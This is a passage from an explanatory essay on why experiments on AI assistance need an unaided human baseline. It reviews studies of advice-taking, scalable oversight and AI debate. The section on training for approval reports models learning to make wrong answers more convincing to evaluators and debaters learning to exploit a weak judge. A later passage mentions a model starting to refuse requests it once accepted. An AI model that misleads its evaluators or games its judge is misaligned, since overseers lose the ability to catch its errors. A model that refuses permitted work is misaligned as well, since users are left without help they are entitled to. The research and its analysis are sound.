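But the update compares studies that differ in many ways besides whether they include explanations. Suppose explanations have no effect, and the benefit is 0.7 when the AI is stronger than the person and 0.1 when the person is stronger. If the AI is stronger in 80% of the studies with explanations and 50% of those without, the average benefits will be 0.58 and 0.40. The studies with explanations look better only because the AI was stronger in more of them. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each characteristic separately and did not correct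 for the number of tests, so they treat such differences as ideas for new experiments.

Even if explanations increase the average benefit of AI assistance, they may not help people notice the AI's mistakes. In the skin cancer experiment, written explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the AI's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong.

### The same trust in good and bad advice

The lie-detection experiment described earlier, from *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, shows why poor advice did harm when people didn't know its quality. For each of five transcripts, the 545 participants guessed which of three game show contestants, all claiming to be the same person, was telling the truth. They then saw GPT-4's guesses and could switch to them.

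GPT-4 was right on 56% of the 132 available transcripts. The researchers varied its accuracy as an adviser by choosing transcripts so that it was right on one, two or three of the five each participant saw. The table gives results for people who did not know how accurate the adviser was.

| AI alone (A) | People's first guesses (H) | Final answers (T) | Benefit (T − H) | Gap to the AI (T − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
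| 20% | 31% | 26% | −5 points | +6 points |
| 40% | 40% | 38% | −2 points | −2 points |
| 60% | 38% | 48% | +10 points | −12 points |

The worst adviser made people less accurate, and the best one made them more accurate. Without the first guesses, the results would suggest instead that people improved on the worst adviser's answers and made the best adviser's answers worse. These real data show the same reversal as the worked example.

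People treated the three advisers almost identically. They expected each to be right about 60% of the time, and switched to its guess on 22%, 24% and 25% of transcripts respectively. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If errors were independent and people switched at those rates regardless of whether the AI was right, they would lose about four points with the worst adviser and gain about eight with the best. The observed changes are close to that, so people's ability to tell good advice from bad seems to have contributed little.

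Participants who knew that the adviser was right on only one transcript in five had a switch rate of 14%, which was low enough to avoid the loss.

The transcripts differed between advisers, and those that GPT-4 usually got wrong were also harder for people. But each comparison of first and final answers uses the same transcripts, so their difficulty can't explain the five-point loss.

### Consultants who did better without GPT-4

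Following AI can also make skilled professionals less accurate, as it did for the clinicians who saw predictions from biased models. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers and the firm designed two sets of tasks from consultants' ordinary work, one that GPT-4 could do well and one that it could not.

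In the first set of tasks, consultants developed a new shoe and planned its launch. Those with GPT-4 completed more of the 18 tasks, worked faster and produced better answers. In the second, consultants used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers tested and revised this case until GPT-4 struggled with it.

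| Group | Correct recommendation | Average rating for coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and a lesson in writing prompts | 60% | 7.3 |

If GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand, comparing the two assisted groups with the AI alone would suggest that they corrected its mistake 60% to 71% of the time. The unaided group's results show that most consultants would not have made that mistake without GPT-4. On the same assumption, about one in six consultants who would have been right alone gave a wrong answer because they had GPT-4, rising to nearly three in ten among those who had also had the lesson.

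The coherence ratings are almost as worrying, because graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations clearer and more persuasive, even when they were wrong. A manager who judged the work by its presentation would have concluded that GPT-4 helped. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that GPT-4 handled the spreadsheet figures correctly but missed the insight in the interviews, so its analysis could easily have looked sound.

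The prompting lesson seems to have worsened performance, although the difference between the two assisted groups was significant only at the 10% level. The lesson taught people to use GPT-4 effectively, which is different from teaching them where it fails.

All 373 consultants in this part of the experiment worked on the same case, which the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 failed on it. The result is good evidence that AI can mislead professionals on work they know well, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens. It is also specific to GPT-4 as of April 2023, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a newer model may handle a task that an older one could not.

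### A task the AI does badly is not necessarily OOD

A model can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model outperformed unaided people on short biographies even though the biographies were OOD. By contrast, the worst adviser's failures on the game show transcripts were ordinary errors on one kind of input, not the result of a shift to a new kind.

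The consultants' task is harder to classify because outsiders don't know what GPT-4 was trained on. It may have been trained on thousands of business cases and still have been poor at combining data from a spreadsheet with a hint from an interview.

The distinction affects which remedy could work. If a model is bad at a whole task, its users can find out by testing it on that task or by seeing it fail repeatedly. If it fails only on rare OOD inputs, it may test well and serve its users well until they encounter such an input. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs wouldn't warn users about a familiar task that the model does badly. The results from the consultants and the game show participants are therefore evidence about how people respond to bad advice, which is one part of the problem with OOD inputs. They don't show how often a shift produces bad advice or whether people notice the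 shift.

### Good answers that never reach the user

AI can also fail to help even when it is much more accurate than the person. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used any source they liked.

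Given the descriptions directly, the chatbots identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, while people using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time. The chatbots alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and their users less than 44.2%. On both measures, the users did no better than the control group.

The scores of people working unaided were needed to show that the chatbots provided no benefit. The chatbots' scores alone would have led readers to expect a large one. Adding the scores of people who used the chatbots would have shown that something was going wrong, but not that these people did no better than they would have without help.

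The formula for T − H assumes that people see the same answer the model gives when tested alone. But a chatbot's user has to describe the problem first, and the chatbot may answer differently if the description leaves something out. Its accuracy on complete, well-written cases is then the wrong figure for A. Real users' messages may differ from the test cases even when the illness is the same.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

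### How much to trust the AI can change with the topic

People often have to decide how much weight to give an AI's answer without knowing how good it is on the kind of question in front of them. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a forecaster in that position can be sure of gaining from the AI. In their basic model, where forecasts are numbers with bell-shaped errors, moving one's own forecast in the direction of the AI's is certain to reduce the average squared error only if

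γ < δ × Var(human forecast | truth) / Var(human forecast)

Here δ is the lowest covariance the forecaster considers plausible between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and γ is the highest they consider plausible between the AI's errors and their own. The fraction is the share of the variation in human forecasts that is error. If that share is 40% and δ is 0.5, γ must be below 0.2 to guarantee a benefit. For a better forecaster, whose share is 20%, γ must be below 0.1. Better forecasters are therefore guaranteed a benefit only if their errors overlap less with the AI's.

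In practice, human and AI errors do overlap. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 on 181 questions about future events, and with those of GPT-5-mini on the results of 43 social science experiments. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 for the future events and 0.22 for the experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable with future events, because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The 0.96 also may not apply to competent forecasters, because the human forecasts of those events had a mean squared error of 0.51, about twice what a person would get by answering 50% to every question.

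Byun and Wilder then tested whether the best way to combine human and AI forecasts carries over to a new topic. They used the rule

combined forecast = β₀ + β₁ × human forecast + β₂ × AI forecast

and estimated the weights from every topic but one. They applied this rule to the remaining topic and compared it with a rule whose weights came from that topic itself. The table gives the mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000, for five of the ten topics in the social science data.

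| New topic | Weights from other topics | Weights from the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration attitudes | 2.94 | 0.47 |
| Race and ethnicity | 2.62 | 0.39 |
| Credibility of sexual misconduct claims | 20.46 | 13.28 |
| Framing | 12.26 | 12.01 |
| Transgender rights | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The borrowed weights made the error more than six times as large on immigration and race, but made almost no difference on framing and transgender rights. In the data on future events, the borrowed weights worked better than local weights for questions about prices, perhaps because the other topics supplied more data.

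The weights represent mathematically how much a person habitually trusts the AI. Someone who had learned from nine topics how far to follow it would be ready for some new topics and badly prepared for others, without knowing which. Byun and Wilder tested whether changes in how closely human and AI forecasts moved together, which anyone can measure before learning the truth, could warn of this problem. Those changes did not reliably predict where weights borrowed from other topics would fail.

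The new topics were OOD for the combining rule, but not necessarily for GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, which may have been trained on a lot of text about immigration. The analysis also combined forecasts by formula, so it doesn't show how people would have changed their forecasts after seeing the AI's. But if the relation between human and AI judgement varies this much between topics in one field, a benefit measured on one kind of OOD input may not hold for another. If a hospital finds that a model helps its doctors with patients from one new clinic, it would have to measure again, with an unaided group, for patients from the next clinic.

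## What does an unaided baseline tell us when the AI is stronger than the person?

Some yes-or-no questions are so technical that people working alone score 50%, no better than guessing. If an AI gets 90% of them right, anyone who copies its answers also scores 90%, and the benefit of assistance (T − H) is 40 points. A careful reviewer might correct five of the AI's ten errors per hundred questions and change one right answer to a wrong one, scoring 94% for a benefit of 44 points. Both copying and good oversight look like large gains over working unaided, and they differ by only four points.

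Most of the evidence about oversight comes from the ten questions the AI gets wrong. Ten is a small sample, and these questions may differ from the rest, for example because they are OOD.

An unaided baseline is most useful on questions the AI gets wrong, because it shows whether people could have answered them correctly without the AI. Suppose people with AI advice answer 30% of these questions correctly. If unaided people answer 80% correctly, the advice led people away from right answers they would have reached alone, and hiding it on such questions would help. If unaided people answer only 35% correctly, most of them lack the knowledge to catch the AI's errors, and the task needs reviewers who know more.

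### Between the novice and the expert

*Scalable oversight* is the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design for this called "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task on which the AI is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and the researchers then use the experts' answers to judge how well the participants did.

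Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early version with a chatbot and two sets of four-option questions, MMLU and QuALITY. The MMLU questions came largely from practice exams. The QuALITY questions were about stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit per question.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
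| People alone (H) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, best result (A) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI (T) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Assisted people beat both unaided people and the AI, but only five people worked on each task. The researchers excluded the best person on each task because that person did better alone than the AI did. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which people supervising an AI stronger than themselves could not expect. On the exam questions, a confidence-weighted vote among the four remaining people scored 66.0% without any AI, as good as the best AI result.

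In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people were right less often on the exam questions after longer conversations with the AI. They suggest that people succeeded partly through a simple habit of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the AI.

A rough calculation supports this. If people know a share k of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, then H = k + (1 − k)/4, and an H of 57.2% makes k about 43%. If they copy the AI on everything else, and it is equally accurate on those questions, then

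T = k + (1 − k)A

The AI was right 57.2% of the time when asked each question directly, with no special prompting. The formula gives a T of 75.6%, almost exactly what the participants scored. They could have reached that score without catching any of the AI's mistakes on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

With this habit, the gap to the AI (T − A) is k(1 − A) and the benefit of assistance is (1 − k)(A − 1/4). Both are about 18 points when the AI is right 57.2% of the time. When it is right 95% of the time, the benefit grows to 40 points and the gap shrinks to 2. The gap disappears once the AI correctly answers every question its users know the answer to.

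Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, using questions chosen to be hard for anyone without specialist knowledge. Each person answered four yes-or-no-style questions alone, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The AI's answers were right on exactly three of the four, or 75%. People scored 55% alone and 71% after the discussion, so assistance raised their scores by 16 points, but copying the AI's answers would have raised them by 20.

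The AI was wrong on 192 occasions, one per person, and people ended up right on 72 of them. A coin toss would have been right on about 96. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, or about a fifth of the AI's errors, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from what the AI told them, which is the kind of oversight the researchers hoped to see. People also rejected roughly 100 of the AI's 576 right answers.

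Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. In a second experiment, people searched the web to check an AI's answers and became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

### Two AIs argue and a person decides

Showing both sides is a simple form of *debate*, in which two AIs defend opposite answers and a human judge picks one. Experimenters usually compare it with a single adviser who argues for one answer, and they assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Someone who always copies the adviser therefore scores 50%, and experimenters can use the items with bad advice to test whether people resist it. This gives them enough errors to study, but the errors are assigned and may differ from the mistakes the AI would make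 naturally.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after hearing a single human adviser. With AIs in those roles, the figures were 78% and 80%, and the difference was not significant. Judges did better when the single AI argued for the wrong answer, because the AIs of 2023 were bad at defending false claims.

Two later experiments recorded what judges believed beforehand, so each judge's first answer served as the unaided baseline.

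| Experiment | With debate | With a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Science and technology claims (2026) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The COVID-19 results from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) are more convincing, because both groups started at about the same level and finished ten points apart. The single adviser lowered accuracy most among people who started with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

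Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the results in the second row in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. For each topic, they recruited about as many people with false general beliefs as with true ones, which is one reason the starting scores were so low. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the final 57.6% was not clearly better than guessing. The percentages imply groups of only 80 to 90 people, so the nine-point difference between the two final scores could also be due to chance.

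Several AI models also judged these claims. The commercial ones were right about 84% to 93% of the time before reading any debate and without instructions to hold a particular belief. A person who copied any of these would have done far better than the people who read a debate. Copying is safe only if the AI is honest, though, and debate is meant to work when nobody knows whether it is. Still, the experiment shows that when the AI is much stronger than people, a 16-point improvement over working unaided can leave them far less accurate than the AI alone.

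The problem seems to grow with the AI's ability. Recchia and colleagues describe *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) as finding that when judges had a single adviser, they agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites similar results from four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger.

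### Training an AI to win approval

Developers often train language models on human ratings of their answers, which rewards answers that people believe, whether or not they are true. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that such training made a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators.

An unaided baseline can miss a decline in reviewers' ability to catch the AI's errors. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time before and after training. Reviewers approve 90% of its right answers throughout, but training raises their approval of its wrong ones from 30% to 60%. The share of answers they judge correctly falls from 86% to 80%, even though total approval rises from 78% to 84%, which looks like progress. If people would score 50% unaided, assistance still appears to help by 30 points after training, although reviewers now miss twice as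 many errors.

Debate does not remove the incentive to persuade. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 research in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Developers who won't work without AI

An unaided baseline also requires people willing to work without AI. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had trouble finding them for its second experiment on software developers (METR, 2026). In the first experiment, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The second began in August 2025 with 57 developers. They proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

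Ten developers from the first experiment took part again, and they now finished tasks 18% faster with AI. The 47 new developers were 4% faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI might have had no effect. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the experiment was missing developers and tasks that would have shown it. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

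Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 70 tasks and 60% on 30 others of the same length, for an average saving of 25%. If developers keep half of those 30 out of the study, the measured saving falls to about 19%. Random assignment is still fair for the tasks that remain, but those tasks no longer represent the developers' work.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a more serious problem because it happens after random assignment. If people abandon the tasks that take longest without AI, the tasks they do finish will make working without AI look faster than it is.

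METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments. It is also considering fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would also reduce developers' selection of tasks, but even more people might refuse to join.

An experiment on OOD inputs could overstate the harm from using the AI if less accurate people refuse to take part. Suppose the model is right on 60% of these inputs and everyone switches to its answer in 60% of disagreements. Volunteers who are right 75% of the time alone would lose 9 percentage points by using it. If the people who refused are right only 65% of the time alone, they would lose 3 points.

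### When the baseline loses its skill

People who do agree to work unaided may be worse at it than they used to be. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps. Before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it.

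The comparison was not randomised. The later patients were slightly younger, though more of them were men, who have more adenomas. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other changes over those few months could have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the result an early signal and reports finding no other direct evidence of lost skill.

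*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it, though the margin of error still allows for a loss of about five percentage points. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but showed no significant lasting change. A commentary on a further study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls its results reassuring. The Polish result therefore justifies measuring skill over time, but is not yet enough to assume that AI erodes it.

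Any such loss would distort later trials. If doctors at the Polish centres using AI found adenomas in, say, 27% of patients, that would be 4.6 percentage points above their current unaided rate but 1.4 points below their rate before AI arrived. The first comparison shows whether switching the AI off today would hurt patients, and the second shows whether introducing it helped them.

On OOD inputs, an AI can look less harmful because people have lost skill. In the worked example from earlier sections, people score 70% alone on these inputs and 64% with the model, a loss of 6 points. If months of using the model reduce their unaided accuracy to 64%, the same switch rate gives an assisted score of 61.6%. The measured harm shrinks to 2.4 points, although people with the model now score 8.4 points lower than they would have alone if they had never used it.

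### A reference point that keeps moving

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run experiments on how AI affects human performance. Several had trouble deciding what "without AI" should mean. Programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, so a control group always has some technology, and the measured benefit is relative to that technology.

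The assisted group also changes over time. One interviewee expected complete novices to gain little from AI at first and more after six months of practice. Another noticed, while the team was planning its experiment, that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, though its name had not changed. A result from one year may therefore not apply to the next year's users or model.

Updating the baseline creates its own bias, which one interviewee compared to a frog in slowly heating water. Suppose a regulator would act if a new model raised people's success rate by 5 points, and each model raises it by 3 points over the one before. If each trial's control group uses the previous model, the regulator won't act on any of five releases, even though together they raise the success rate by 15 points. A fixed baseline, such as people with the tools of 2022, would show the full increase,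 but it gets harder to recreate each year.

### Which baseline for which decision?

The case against unaided baselines is that people no longer work unaided. If every programmer at a firm uses AI, the firm gains little from learning how they would do without it, and the few who agree to be tested that way are unusual. Paskov and colleagues also warn that outdated baselines can produce unrealistic comparisons.

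An unaided baseline is most worth keeping when a person's job is to check the AI. Comparing assisted people with the AI alone shows whether their review improves accuracy, without needing an unaided group. But if review doesn't improve accuracy, only an unaided group can show whether the reviewers lack the knowledge or have it but defer to the AI. Their unaided ability also matters whenever the AI fails or goes offline.

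| Decision | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| Whether to give staff a new model | Similar staff with the tools they use now |
| Whether to keep human review of an AI that could act alone | The AI alone, plus unaided people on the items it gets wrong |
| Whether staff could cope if the AI failed | Current users working without it |
| Whether using the AI has eroded skill | The same people before they had it, or similar people who never did |
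| Whether a model could help novices do something dangerous | Novices with the internet and other tools they already have |

The last decision needs a task that very few people in the control group can complete. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten novices to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Within two attempts, four of the five with AI succeeded, as did three of the five with only the internet. Because so many people in the control group succeeded, the experiment had little room to show a benefit from AI, and ten people were too few anyway.

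In a misuse test, novices who copy the AI's instructions are as dangerous as novices who understand them, so an unaided score near zero is ideal. In a test of human oversight, an unaided score that low would make copying the AI look like success.

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, many thresholds for dangerous capabilities don't specify whether the people in the comparison already have AI. Without that detail, two evaluators could test the same model on the same task and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.
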